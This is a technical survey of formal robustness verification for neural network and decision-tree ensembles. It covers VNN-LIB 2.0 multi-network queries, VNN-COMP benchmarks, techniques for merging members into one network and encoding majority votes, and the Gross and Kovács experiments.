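The line `isomorphic-to` means that B has the same structure as A but possibly different weights. The alternative, `equal-to`, means that both declarations refer to the same model file, as in a monotonicity query. If the members have different architectures, the user leaves out both statements. Neither statement may refer to a network whose own declaration contains one, so in a five-member ensemble B, C, D and E would all refer to A.

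Roy and colleagues expect these statements to improve efficiency "drastically", because a solver can transfer its deductions from one network to another. They report no measurements. Their examples of isomorphic networks are a network before and after retraining, or before and after quantisation, which stores the weights with less precision. The weights may change little in either case. Independently trained ensemble members usually have very different weights, so ensembles would probably benefit less.

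The user matches the names in the declarations to ONNX files only when starting the verifier. This is convenient for ensembles, because one query text per perturbation ball would work for all 45 pairs in an ensemble of ten members with the same architecture. However, the files in a query must all use the same version of ONNX's operator set, so a developer who exported the members at different times may have to re-export some.

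Both members of a merged network read the same input by construction, but separately declared networks each have their own inputs, which the query has to equate one coordinate at a time. For a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image, this takes 784 equalities for each member after the first. A verifier that ignored these equalities would establish only whether each member can err somewhere in the ball, not whether both can err on the same input.

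How well the language copes with a combination rule depends on the rule. Averaging logits needs only addition. The constraint

```
(assert (>= (+ YA[1] YB[1]) (+ YA[0] YB[0])))
```

states that class 1 has at least as high an average as class 0. The language has no exponential function, so a query cannot convert logits into probabilities. To average probabilities, the user would need network files that already end in a softmax layer and a verifier that supports one.

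Version 2.0 can express majority voting with "and" and "or", but the formula becomes long and is not easy for a solver to handle. A wrong class wins a five-member vote if any three members choose it, and there are ten ways to choose three members from five. With ten classes, the query has to cover those ten groups for each of the nine wrong classes, or 90 cases. With nine members, it has to cover 1,134.

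### Which verifiers accept the new queries

Ladner and colleagues report that every regular benchmark in 2026 came in a VNN-LIB 2.0 version, but every one also came in version 1.0. Verifiers fell back on the old version whenever the input contained something they did not recognise, so a verifier could complete the whole regular track without reading a second network declaration. The new standard also lets a verifier report that it accepts only single networks. Roy and colleagues included this option so that developers could adopt the format without supporting all its features.

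Four benchmarks, all in the extended track, were available only in version 2.0. Two are variants of ACAS Xu named "isomorphic" and "monotonic", each with 50 of the year's 3,618 queries. The organisers had not received descriptions of them, but the names match the uses that Roy and colleagues give for `isomorphic-to` and `equal-to`, so both probably involve two networks or two copies of the same network.

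| Verifier | Evidence of support for several networks in 2026 |
|---|---|
| PyRAT | Its developers state that it accepts several networks and inputs |
| $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN | Best score on all six extended benchmarks, including both ACAS Xu variants |
| Vibecheck | 574 of 600 points in the extended track |
| CORA | 158 of 200 points on the two ACAS Xu variants, its only extended benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | Entered only the regular track |
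| SobolBox | Reads only VNN-LIB 1.0 |

The best verifier on each benchmark gets 100 points, and the others get proportionally fewer. Vibecheck lost only 26 points over six benchmarks, so it must have come close to the leader on both ACAS Xu variants. At least three verifiers therefore seem to handle these queries well, and PyRAT's developers claim that it supports them. They attribute this to zonotopes that record how the inputs and networks depend on one another, information that a mutual-error query needs.

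The scores do not show how the other verifiers handle several networks internally. Some may merge them. Agate, for example, turns a network and its query into a single model before solving. If the verifier does the merging, users no longer have to write the script, but the solver still has to process one large network.

No ensemble appears among the 23 benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe for 2026. It is too early to conclude much from this, because designers had only about six months between the release of version 2.0 and the end of the proposal period. The organisers intend to move fully to version 2.0 in 2027. If ensembles are still missing after a few competitions that use it, the file format will seem a poor explanation for their absence.

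Ensembles benefit from version 2.0 of the format, but they don't seem to have been the reason for it. Besides teacher–student and encoder–decoder systems, Roy and colleagues cite monotonicity, global robustness (robustness everywhere, not just around chosen inputs) and checking that a network still behaves the same after retraining or quantisation. These tasks involve comparing networks, comparing runs of one network, or passing one network's output to another, but none involves combining several answers into a decision.

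### Who asks for proofs

The competition also gives some indirect evidence about demand. Verifier developers proposed 13 of the 22 benchmarks described in the 2025 report, and the $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN team alone proposed seven. The stated aims of these benchmarks include larger networks, new architectures, faster proofs and tests for bugs in verifiers. Verifier developers would naturally want a benchmark to do these things, but these aims are weak evidence of what users of neural networks need.

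Only one of the 22 came from a company, Collins Aerospace, which proposed three networks that estimate the remaining useful life of a mechanical component, such as a bearing, from a series of sensor readings. The company says that aviation authorities require high-assurance methods before they approve safety-critical functions. The properties to be verified are specific to the application. One type requires the estimate to stay stable when between 2 and 16 sensor values change by 5 to 40 per cent, and another requires it to stay within an expected range under given conditions.

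The three networks differ in size and in how much sensor data they read. The benchmark treats them as separate test cases of increasing complexity and does not combine their estimates. The company develops safety-critical systems and has a clear need for proofs, yet it asked for proofs about single networks. One benchmark from one company cannot establish what the industry wants, but it shows that an interest in safety does not always lead to an interest in ensembles.

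Aircraft designers have long used dissimilar redundancy, in which separately designed systems perform the same function so that one design error does not disable all of them. An ensemble is similar, but its members often have the same architecture and training data, so they can make the same errors. A developer who wanted to count the members as redundant would need evidence that they do not fail together, and a mutual-error proof would provide it for the inputs it covers. If certification authorities came to accept ensembles as a form of redundancy, demand for such proofs could grow quickly.

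Running several networks takes more computing resources, which could also reduce demand, but the effect depends on the networks' size. Five ACAS Xu networks have about 65,000 parameters in total, roughly as many as the smallest of the three Collins networks. For controllers of this size the increase is small on most hardware, and Sadig and colleagues argued that safety-critical users may accept a much larger one. Resource use is a better explanation for low demand when the networks are large image classifiers.

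Developers can avoid the extra computation of running an ensemble through distillation, which means training a single network to imitate the ensemble's outputs. The distilled network keeps some of the ensemble's accuracy, and ordinary verifiers can check it directly. A developer who uses it has no reason to ask for a proof about the ensemble, because the two may disagree on some inputs and a guarantee for one does not carry over to the other. How much distillation, or the computation needed to run ensembles, has reduced interest in verifying them is a matter of inference.

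### Claims to be first

The researchers who did verify ensembles seem to have built little on one another's work. Gross and colleagues published a method for the robustness of ensembles in 2020, as did Jonas and Evans. Yet Amir and colleagues called their 2022 work a "first attempt", and Kovács and colleagues still placed theirs "among the first" in 2025.

The later claims may be fair if read narrowly. Amir and colleagues used a verifier to decide which networks to combine, which differs from certifying an existing ensemble, and Kovács and colleagues concentrated on soft voting. But the field must be small if researchers can still plausibly claim to be among the first after five years. It is also scattered. Developers of single-network verifiers compete on the same benchmarks every year and can hardly overlook one another's results, but VNN-COMP has given ensemble researchers no common problem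 on which to compare their methods.

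## Theory: turning an ensemble into one network

Ensemble researchers have had no shared benchmark, but they have not needed a new kind of verifier for one common type of ensemble, which averages its members' logits. A short script can turn such an ensemble into a single network that existing verifiers accept. This is the technical basis for the view that an ensemble is just a larger network, though how well that view holds depends on the combination rule.

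### Merging members that average their logits

Amir and colleagues describe the construction in an appendix. The merged network has one input layer, which feeds every member. The members' hidden layers run in parallel, with no connections between members. Their old output layers become one more hidden layer, and a new output layer averages the members' logits for each class.

Suppose each of $k$ members has one hidden layer, so that member $i$ computes

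$$Z_i(x)=V_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_i x+b_i)+c_i .$$

Stacking the members' first-layer weights on top of one another and placing their second-layer weights side by side gives

$$Z(x)=\tfrac1k\begin{bmatrix}V_1&\cdots&V_k\end{bmatrix}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\begin{bmatrix}W_1\\ \vdots\\ W_k\end{bmatrix}x+\begin{bmatrix}b_1\\ \vdots\\ b_k\end{bmatrix}\right)+\tfrac1k\sum_i c_i .$$

The combined network has the same form as a single member, with $k$ times as many hidden neurons. Averaging is linear, so it can be folded into the last layer's weights and adds no ReLU.

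The digit classifiers that Amir and colleagues used have 784 inputs, 30 ReLUs and 10 outputs each, so five of them merge into a network with 150 ReLUs. Conversely, anyone could turn an ordinary network with 150 hidden neurons into an ensemble by dividing the neurons into five groups of 30 and multiplying the output weights by five. For networks of this shape, the only difference between an ensemble and a single network is how the developer trained the weights.

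Merging deeper members produces a network with many zero weights. If each of five members has 10,000 weights between two layers of 100 neurons, the merged network has 250,000 weights between the corresponding layers, and 200,000 of them are zero. Members of different depths can also be merged by adding ReLU layers to the shallower ones. A shallower member's ReLU outputs are never negative, so the added layers leave them unchanged, and the added ReLUs are always active.

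The encoding therefore grows only linearly with the number of members. In one type of query, Kovács and colleagues compare two five-member ensembles that share four members. They report that for networks with 64 ReLUs, this query has 1,632 variables: 784 for the shared input, 138 for each of the six distinct networks, and 20 for the summed logits of the two ensembles. They add the logits without dividing by five because division would not change which class scores highest.

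### Averaging probabilities instead

This construction does not cover averaging probabilities, which can give a different class from summing logits, as in the earlier example with cats and dogs. For example, three members might have two-class logits of (10, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 2). The logits sum to 10 and 4, so the first class wins. After softmax, the members give the first class probabilities of 0.99995, 0.12 and 0.12. These average 0.41, so the second class wins with 0.59. The second class also wins under majority voting, by two votes to one.

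The logarithm of a softmax probability is the logit minus a term that is the same for every class. Adding logits therefore ranks the classes in the same order as multiplying probabilities, so the winner is the class with the highest geometric mean probability. *Coupled Ensembles of Neural Networks* (2017) gives a short proof. In the example, the geometric means are 0.24 and 0.03. The first member gives the second class a probability of only 0.00005, which nearly rules that class out when the probabilities are multiplied.

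Some developers average logits, and others average probabilities. *The Relative Performance of Ensemble Methods with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) recommends averaging after softmax, because different networks may produce logits on different scales. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) reports the opposite for ensembles that mix audio and video classifiers. On one dataset, averaging logits was most accurate at every ensemble size from two to eight, and averaging uncalibrated probabilities was least accurate. A developer might therefore choose to average logits for accuracy alone, and the resulting ensemble would also be easier to verify.

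To verify averaged probabilities, a verifier needs limits on the softmax function. Simple ones are easy to compute. If each wrong class's logit minus the correct class's logit lies between $l_j$ and $u_j$, the probability $p$ of the correct class satisfies

$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_j e^{u_j}}\;\le\;p\;\le\;\frac{1}{1+\sum_j e^{l_j}} .$$

With two classes and a logit difference between $-2$ and 2, $p$ lies between 0.12 and 0.88. These limits are constants, so averaging them over the members assumes that every member reaches its worst case on the same input.

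Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, derived curved bounds that relate each member's probabilities to its logits, which depend on the shared input. They used these to bound how far an ensemble's confidence in the correct class can fall. For an ensemble of five networks that classify digits, the geometric mean probability of the correct class over 100 test images was 0.90 on the original images. Their bounds imply that it stays above about 0.78 if each pixel changes by at most 2/256 of its range, and above about 0.50 at 4/256. Like Gross and colleagues three years earlier, they believed that nobody had yet studied how to verify the robustness of deep ensembles.

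These limits give proofs, but the method is incomplete, and a complete method may not exist. With two classes, softmax reduces to the sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, proved that deciding every query about networks with sigmoids and similar activations is equivalent to a problem that Alfred Tarski posed in the 1950s. Tarski asked whether an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers that uses addition, multiplication and the exponential function. The problem was still open when they wrote.

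An ensemble of ReLU networks is probably an easier case, because exponentials appear only at the end. Once a solver fixes which ReLUs are active, every logit is a linear function of the input, and a two-class query then involves only one layer of sigmoids. *Verisig* (2018) proves that queries about sigmoid networks with one hidden layer are decidable under mild assumptions about the weights. This suggests that a complete method is possible for two-class ensembles, though neither paper considers ensembles. The open problem does not arise if the user accepts a small error tolerance. Isac and colleagues cite an earlier result that computing a network's output range to within a tolerance is NP-complete, for sigmoids as well as ReLUs.

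### Encoding a majority vote

Kovács and colleagues avoided majority voting because of the many ways in which votes can fall. But an encoding does not have to list them. Mixed-integer programming, which represents an unstable ReLU with a variable that is 0 or 1, can represent a vote in the same way. Let $v_{i,c}$ be 1 if member $i$ votes for class $c$. For every other class $j$, require

$$Z_{i,c}\;\ge\;Z_{i,j}-M\,(1-v_{i,c}),$$

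where $M$ is larger than any possible difference between two logits. Bound propagation can supply such a number. If $v_{i,c}=1$, class $c$ must score at least as high as every other class. If $v_{i,c}=0$, the constraint has no effect. A wrong class $c$ wins a majority among $k$ members if

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} v_{i,c}\;\ge\;\lfloor k/2\rfloor+1 .$$

With ten classes, a user can run nine queries, one for each wrong class. For an ensemble of 15 members, each query has 15 vote variables, 135 comparisons between logits and one constraint that counts the votes. Listing every winning group, as a VNN-LIB formula does, would take 57,915 cases.

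A verifier that accepts only ReLU networks can also handle the vote. Let $m_i$ be member $i$'s logit for class $c$ minus its highest logit for any other class. With an odd number of members, and leaving ties aside, class $c$ has a majority exactly when the median of the $m_i$ is positive. ReLUs can compute a median, because

$$\max(a,b)=a+\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a),\qquad \min(a,b)=b-\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a).$$

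For three members, the median is $\max(\min(m_1,m_2),\min(\max(m_1,m_2),m_3))$, which takes three ReLUs. With ten classes, computing the three $m_i$ takes another 24. In the two-class example, the values of $m_i$ for the second class are $-10$, 2 and 2. Their median is 2, so the second class wins the vote, but their mean is $-2$, so it loses under logit averaging.

Isac and colleagues prove more generally that any property built from linear inequalities with "and", "or" and "not" reduces to a question about which values a network's output can reach. They do not mention voting, but a majority vote over the outputs of a merged network is a property of this kind. Verifiers can therefore express majority voting, but the vote adds points at which a solver may have to split. Bounds can remove some of these points. For example, if a member provably never votes for class $c$ in the ball, its vote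 variable is 0 from the start.

### Complexity classes and case counts

Verifying a single ReLU network is NP-complete, and so is verifying an ensemble merged into one network, so worst-case complexity is not a reason to prefer single networks. A claim that a query is SAT can be checked in polynomial time given a list of the ReLUs that are active at the counterexample, because the rest of the query is then a linear programme. The same check works for a merged network, with a list $k$ times as long and, for majority voting, a record of each member's vote. The ensemble problem is also at least as hard as the single-network problem, because a single network is an ensemble with one member. Gross and colleagues' hardness theorem concerns randomised attacks, which are a different problem.

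It also gives little indication of how fast the work grows as members are added. One of Amir and colleagues' digit classifiers, with 30 ReLUs, has at most $2^{30}$ activation patterns, or about a billion. Five of them examined separately have at most about five billion in total. Merged into one network, they have up to $2^{150}$, or about $10^{45}$, because each pattern in one member might occur together with any pattern in the others. The encoding is five times as large as for one classifier, but the maximum number of patterns is about $10^{36}$ times as large. Amir and colleagues describe this exponential growth, and many of their queries about full ensembles timed out.

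That maximum can be far too pessimistic, however. When there are few inputs, most patterns are impossible. In a network with one hidden layer, each ReLU switches on or off along a flat boundary in the input space, and $n$ such boundaries divide a space of $d$ dimensions into at most

$$\sum_{j=0}^{d}\binom{n}{j}$$

regions. With five inputs, 30 ReLUs allow at most 174,437 patterns, and 150 ReLUs allow about 612 million. That is an increase by a factor of about 3,500, which is large but nowhere near $10^{36}$. For a fixed number of inputs, the count grows as a power of the number of members, not exponentially. Deeper networks allow more patterns than this formula gives, but it helps explain why ensembles of small controllers should be much easier to verify than ensembles of image classifiers. With 784 pixels and 150 ReLUs, the formula rules out nothing.

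For images, the difficulty of verification depends on how many ReLUs are unstable in the perturbation ball. Merging does not change the inputs or weights of any hidden neuron, so a ReLU that is stable in a member is also stable in the merged network, and the numbers of unstable ReLUs add up. If each of five members has four unstable ReLUs, the merged network has 20 and at most about a million activation patterns. The limit is the same for one member with 20 unstable ReLUs. An ensemble can therefore be easier to verify than a single network of the same total size if its members are stable or the ball is small.

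Merging can even make a proof easier than it was for the members. For example, suppose two members have margins $0.5+x$ and $0.5-x$ for $x$ between $-1$ and 1. Each is wrong on a quarter of the range, so neither is robust. The average of the two margins is 0.5 everywhere, and bound propagation on the merged network proves this without splitting because the $x$ terms cancel. Real members rarely cancel so exactly, but the example shows that the number of members alone does not determine how hard the proof is.

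### Why tree ensembles received more attention

Verification researchers have long studied ensembles of decision trees. A decision tree compares one input feature at a time with a threshold and follows the matching branch until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. A random forest combines many trees by voting or averaging, and gradient boosting adds the scores of many small trees.

In *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023) explain that a verifier can check a single tree in time proportional to its number of nodes, by listing the leaves that a perturbed input can reach. For tree ensembles, the same problem is NP-complete even when every tree has only one split, so the difficulty comes from combining the trees. Similarly, a single linear classifier is trivial to check, but when several vote, finding an input that as many of them as possible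 misclassify is a classic NP-hard problem.

This may explain why research on tree verification turned to ensembles while research on neural network verification mostly stayed with single networks. Verifying a single tree soon stops being an interesting problem, and Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019) add in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* that single trees may not be good enough for non-trivial applications. Tree researchers had to study ensembles to find a problem that was both hard and useful, whereas a single neural network already provided one. This explanation is an inference, but it fits the complexity results better than any claim that network ensembles are uniquely hard.

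Trees also have a simpler structure. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani point out that each leaf covers an axis-aligned box in the input space. A combination of leaves, one from each tree, is possible only if their boxes overlap, which a program can check by comparing intervals. Checking whether a ReLU pattern is possible means solving a linear programme. Their tool was practical for up to 25 trees and depths of up to 20 on data with few features. Twenty-five full trees of depth 20 would have $2^{500}$ combinations of leaves, but most are impossible. On data with many features, or with many more trees, the number of possible combinations still became too large.

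### The large-spread restriction

Calzavara and colleagues avoid the hardness result by changing how they train the trees. They call an ensemble large-spread if the thresholds that different trees use for the same feature are always more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest perturbation allowed. A perturbed feature can move only within an interval of width $2\varepsilon$, so it can cross thresholds in at most one tree. Attacks on different trees then use different features, so an attacker can combine them without one undoing another.

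Their example of an ensemble without this property has three trees whose first thresholds, all on the same feature, are 10, 12 and 17. The feature's value is 11, and an attacker may change it by up to 2. Lowering it fools the first tree and raising it fools the second, but no single change fools both, so the majority vote is robust. As with networks, checking the members one by one would not show that the vote is robust. The thresholds 12 and 17 are too far apart for an attacker to fool one tree by lowering a value and the other by raising the same value.

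In a large-spread ensemble, the verifier can check the trees one by one. It finds the smallest perturbation that makes each tree misclassify the input, selects the smallest of these that cover a majority of the trees, and checks whether their combined size is within the limit. For $m$ trees with $N$ nodes in total, this takes time proportional to $N+m\log m$. If the limit applies to each feature separately, as in the perturbation balls used for networks, the verifier only has to count the trees that can be made to misclassify the input within that limit.

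*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) shows that large-spread boosted ensembles, which sum their trees' scores, can be verified in linear time when the limit on an attacker's changes applies to each feature separately. When the limit applies to the number of changed features or the total change, the problem is NP-hard again. Each attack then uses up part of the limit and shifts the score by some amount, so choosing the best set of attacks is a version of the knapsack problem. Majority voting over large-spread trees stays tractable under all these limits, so adding scores can make verification harder than voting does, whereas the usual complaint about neural networks is that voting makes it harder.

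Standard training does not produce large-spread ensembles. In the 2023 experiments, any two trees from an ordinary random forest broke the large-spread rule, because trees tend to reuse the same important features and thresholds. The large-spread training algorithm therefore moves thresholds apart, and can also give groups of trees separate features. The boosted version stops later trees from using thresholds too close to those in earlier trees. The 2023 paper reports verification in seconds and better robustness than traditional ensembles, but some loss of accuracy. Verifying the boosted version was up to a hundred times faster than verifying standard boosted ensembles with existing tools.

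### Could networks follow a similar rule?

Calzavara and colleagues listed neural networks as future work in 2023, but spacing out thresholds does not carry over directly. A tree's output stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold, so most small changes have no effect on most trees. A network's logits usually respond to every pixel, even when no ReLU switches, so one small change affects every member of the ensemble.

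Giving the members separate features does carry over. Suppose each member receives its own set of pixels $S_i$, and each pixel may change by at most $\varepsilon$. Let $g_i$ be member $i$'s logit for the correct class minus its logit for some wrong class. An attacker can then choose the worst change for each member independently, so

$$\min_{x}\sum_i g_i(x_{S_i})=\sum_i \min_{x_{S_i}} g_i(x_{S_i}).$$

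The smallest total lead over that wrong class is exactly the sum of the members' smallest leads. Five members with 30 ReLUs each would need at most $5\times2^{30}$ cases for each wrong class, instead of $2^{150}$. Because of the same independence, a wrong class can win a majority vote if and only if more than half of the members can each be made to choose it. Checking each member is still NP-hard because it is a neural network, but the work grows only in proportion to the number of members.

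Five members that divide a 784-pixel image would see about 157 pixels each, and would probably lose much more accuracy than trees that use only a few features anyway. The ensemble would also lose one source of robustness. When members share an input, an attack on one can interfere with an attack on another, as in the three-tree example, so the vote can stay correct even if most members can be fooled individually. Attacks on members with separate pixels never interfere, so the vote is safe from a wrong class only if at least half of the members can individually resist being pushed into choosing it.

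## Experiments that give a solver the whole ensemble

Each member of an ensemble normally takes the whole image as input, so a complete method has to analyze the members together. Few researchers have published experiments in which a solver does this. Gross and colleagues (2020) and Kovács and colleagues (2025) published the two main ones, but neither experiment tests whether a vote stays the same throughout a perturbation ball. Amir and colleagues did test this on five-member ensembles, but many of their queries timed out.

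### A game between an attacker and several classifiers

Gross and colleagues use the word "ensemble" for a set of classifiers from which a defender picks one to use, without combining their outputs. The defender does this to keep an attacker from knowing which classifier to attack. Gross and colleagues take this idea from *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* by Perdomo and Singer (2019).

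A deterministic attack $\delta$ adds one fixed perturbation to each image in a data set $X$. The total change to an image, summed over all its pixels, may not exceed $\varepsilon$. A randomised attack is a finite set $A$ of deterministic attacks with a probability distribution $\mathbb{P}$ over them. The attacker commits to the distribution, and the defender replies with whichever classifier in the set $C$ does best against it. The misclassification value is that classifier's expected error rate:

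$$\mathrm{Val}(A,\mathbb{P})=\min_{c\in C}\;\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mathbb{P}}\bigl[\ell(c,x,\delta(x))\bigr],$$

where $\ell$ is 1 if $c$ misclassifies the perturbed image and 0 otherwise. The set $C$ is $(\varepsilon,\alpha)$-robust if every randomised attack within the limit has a value below $\alpha$.

An attacker can gain by randomising. Suppose moving an image left fools one of two classifiers and moving it right fools the other. Either move alone has a value of 0, because the defender picks the classifier that it doesn't fool. If the attacker tosses a coin to choose the move, each classifier is wrong half the time and the value is 0.5. If the probabilities are instead 0.2 for left and 0.8 for right, the value falls to 0.2.

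By von Neumann's minimax theorem, a robustness proof also implies that the defender can keep the expected error rate below $\alpha$ by drawing a classifier at random with suitable probabilities, provided the attacker cannot see the draw. But the proof does not apply to majority voting. Suppose one perturbation fools both classifiers A and B, and nothing fools C. The misclassification value is 0 because the defender can always pick C, but in a majority vote A and B outvote C.

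### What the hardness theorem covers

Gross and colleagues prove that deciding whether some randomised attack reaches a value of $\alpha$ is NP-hard. Their proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a single network has an input within given limits that produces an output within given limits. For each upper or lower limit, they build a classifier that errs exactly when the limit holds. A network with $n$ inputs and $m$ outputs yields $2(n+m)$ classifiers, and a single perturbation fools all of them if and only if it satisfies all the original limits.

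All the difficulty in this construction comes from the network in the original query. The theorem therefore proves that the game is at least as hard as verifying one network, but not that having several classifiers makes the game harder.

Perdomo and Singer consider linear classifiers and prove that finding the attacker's best reply to a randomising defender is NP-complete when the number of classifiers grows with the number of inputs. If the number of classifiers is fixed, the problem takes polynomial time. The classifiers divide the input space into one region for each combination of answers, and because they are linear, every region is convex and easy to search. Three classifiers with two classes give at most 8 regions, and five with ten classes give at most 100,000, so small ensembles of linear classifiers stay manageable. Adding members can still make a problem hard, even without ReLUs.

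### How many attacks a proof has to consider

The solver needs a limit on how many deterministic attacks a mix can contain. Gross and colleagues prove that $(|X|+1)^{|C|}$ are always enough. For each classifier, an attack causes between 0 and $|X|$ errors, so there are at most $(|X|+1)^{|C|}$ possible lists of error counts. If two attacks have the same list, the attacker can drop one and give its probability to the other without changing the value. With four images and three classifiers, the limit is $5^3=125$ attacks.

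A classical result on matrix games lowers this to $|C|$, or three attacks in the same example. Each attack can be represented as a point whose coordinates are its error rates on the classifiers, and a mix of attacks is a weighted average of these points. The best mix must lie on the surface of the solid that the points span, because from inside it the attacker could raise every coordinate. With three classifiers the solid is three-dimensional, and every point on its surface lies in a triangle with attacks at its corners, so three attacks suffice.

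Shapley and Snow proved the general theorem in 1950, and Raghavan presents it in *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games*. Koolen (2015), in *Bimatrix Games*, gives a short proof that some optimal pair of strategies has both players mixing the same number of options. Smirnov (2018), in *General Theorem on a Finite Support of Mixed Strategy*, extends the limit to games in which one player has infinitely many options, as an attacker who can vary pixels continuously does.

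The number of attacks affects the size of the solver's problem because the encoding evaluates every classifier on every image under every attack. With three classifiers and four images, 125 attacks would require 1,500 copies of a network in one problem, while three attacks require 36.

### Z3 and Gurobi on 29 small problems

Gross and colleagues tested the method on classifiers that separate two digits, such as 7 and 8, or two traffic signs. Of the 29 benchmarks, 28 have three classifiers and four images, and one has two of each. The images range from 6 by 6 to 10 by 10 pixels. They gave two general-purpose solvers, the SMT solver Z3 and the mixed-integer solver Gurobi, two hours for each problem.

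Z3 solved four of the 29 and never proved an ensemble robust. Gurobi solved 27, 17 of them in less than a minute. It found attacks in 19 cases and proved robustness in the other eight. Both solvers received the same mathematical problem, so the choice of solver accounted for much of the ensembles' apparent difficulty.

The proofs differ in how much they establish. Gurobi's UNSAT answer covers only mixes with as many attacks as the query specified, usually far fewer than 125.

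| Benchmark | Classifiers | Attacks allowed | $\varepsilon$ | $\alpha$ | Time (s) | Proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, digits 3 and 6 | 2 | 9 | 0.005 | 1 | 7 | All randomised attacks |
| 21, digits 7 and 8 | 3 | 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 4 | All randomised attacks |
| 22, digits 7 and 8 | 3 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 4 | Mixes of two attacks |
| 23, digits 7 and 8 | 3 | 7 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 71 | All randomised attacks |
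| 24, digits 0 and 2 | 3 | 27 | 0.01 | 1 | 108 | All randomised attacks |
| 25, digits 0 and 2 | 3 | 30 | 0.01 | 1 | 120 | All randomised attacks |
| 26, traffic signs | 3 | 2 | 0.01 | 1 | 17 | All randomised attacks |
| 28, traffic signs | 3 | 3 | 0.01 | 1 | 45 | All randomised attacks |

When $\alpha$ is 1, the number of attacks makes no difference. A mix can reach a value of 1 only if every attack in it fools every classifier on every image, and then any one of those attacks would be enough on its own. Benchmark 23 has a lower threshold, but it allows seven attacks and the matrix-game result requires only three. Seven would not have been enough under the paper's limit of 125.

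Benchmark 22 allows two attacks, but reaching its threshold of 0.9 might require three. Three classifiers and four images give an attack twelve chances to cause an error. Suppose that every attack fails at least once, as Gurobi proved for benchmark 21, whose listed settings are otherwise the same. In any mix of two attacks, one has a probability of at least one half, so some classifier is right about one of its four images at least half the time. The value is then at most $1-\tfrac18=0.875$, which is below the threshold whatever the networks are like. Three attacks, each failing on a different classifier, could reach $1-\tfrac1{12}\approx0.917$. The UNSAT answer for benchmark 22 therefore adds no information to the result for benchmark 21, and it leaves open whether three attacks could pass the threshold.

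Even the proofs that cover all randomised attacks establish fairly little. With $\alpha=1$, a set of classifiers counts as robust if, for at least one image in the data set, no single perturbation fools all of them. An attacker might still be able to fool all three classifiers on the other three images.

The size of the perturbations also limits what we can learn from the results. Every proof is for an $\varepsilon$ of 0.3 or less, and every attack that Gurobi found is for an $\varepsilon$ of 50 or more. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, a total change of 0.3 is about a thousandth of one pixel's range. If they run from 0 to 1, an $\varepsilon$ of 60 lets the attacker turn an entirely black 6-by-6 image white. No benchmark uses an $\varepsilon$ between 0.3 and 50, where the answer would be hardest to guess.

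For the 19 benchmarks with attacks, Gross and colleagues also computed the best attack on each individual classifier and mixed these attacks equally. The mix had a value of 0.33 every time, as one would expect if each attack fooled only the classifier it was made for. The best single attack from the same set had a value between 0.25 and 0.75. Given all three classifiers together, Gurobi found an attack with a value of 1 in every case. The solver therefore found shared weaknesses that attacks on individual members missed, though such weaknesses are not very surprising with perturbations this large.

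These tests barely measure the effect of ensemble size, because 28 of the 29 benchmarks have three classifiers. The number of attacks does vary. In one pair of otherwise similar benchmarks, raising it from 4 to 10 increased Gurobi's time from 19 to 76 seconds. Gross and colleagues attribute most of the differences in running time to the number and type of layers, especially convolutional and max-pooling layers. Benchmarks 28 and 29 have identical listed settings, yet Gurobi took 45 seconds on one and did not finish the other in two hours.

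### Replacing one of five members

Kovács and colleagues study ensembles in the usual sense, with five members whose outputs are averaged. They ask whether the ensemble's decision would still hold if one member failed. To imitate a failure, they train networks on the MNIST handwritten digits with three of the ten digits left out, for example 0, 1 and 2. Such a network tends to misclassify the missing digits.

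They then put three kinds of query to the verifier Marabou:

- Replacement: is there an input on which the intact ensemble and the same ensemble with one faulty member choose different digits?
- Removal: is there an input on which the ensemble with the faulty member and the four remaining members alone choose different digits?
- Equivalence: is there an input on which the ensemble with the faulty member disagrees with itself? The right answer is always UNSAT, and the purpose was to see how the solver handles such cases.

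Each query merges the networks and sums their logits. Let $s_i$ and $s'_i$ be the summed logits for class $i$ in the two ensembles. They disagree if, for some pair of classes $i$ and $j$,

$$s_i\ge s_k\ \text{ for every class } k,\qquad\text{and}\qquad s'_i\le s'_j-0.001 .$$

In words, class $i$ wins in the first ensemble but loses to $j$ in the second. Marabou accepts only non-strict inequalities, so the small constant approximates "strictly less". With ten classes, there are 90 ordered pairs $(i, j)$ to consider.

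Kovács and colleagues ran each kind of query on 50 ensembles for each of four choices of missing digits and each of five network designs, with a limit of 1,200 seconds. The designs have very different numbers of ReLUs.

| Members | ReLUs in one member | Replacement query (six networks) | Removal query (five networks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dense, 32 hidden neurons | 32 | 192 | 160 |
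| Dense, 64 hidden neurons | 64 | 384 | 320 |
| Convolutional, 16 filters | 10,816 | 64,896 | 54,080 |
| Convolutional, 32 filters | 21,632 | 129,792 | 108,160 |

For the linear and dense designs, most replacement and removal queries were SAT, and a few were UNSAT. On every convolutional ensemble, Marabou used up the machine's 32 gigabytes of memory and crashed.

Kovács and colleagues suspect that the convolutional layers caused the crashes. A convolutional filter produces an output for nearly every position in the image, so one member of the larger convolutional design already has 56 times as many ReLUs as the largest dense query. The researchers did not run Marabou on a single convolutional member, so we can't tell whether it would have crashed on that too, and the crashes aren't clear evidence that ensembles are too large to verify.

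Marabou also crashed on some equivalence queries about dense ensembles, which are small. These queries should have been trivial, because the published variable counts imply that both copies of the ensemble used the same ten sums, so $s'_i$ and $s_i$ were the same variable. The conditions then require $s_i$ to be at least $s_j$ and also at least 0.001 below $s_j$, which is impossible whatever the networks compute. The crashes therefore look more like a software problem than a sign of how hard ensembles are, and the UNSAT answers to these queries are little evidence that the solver can prove anything about networks.

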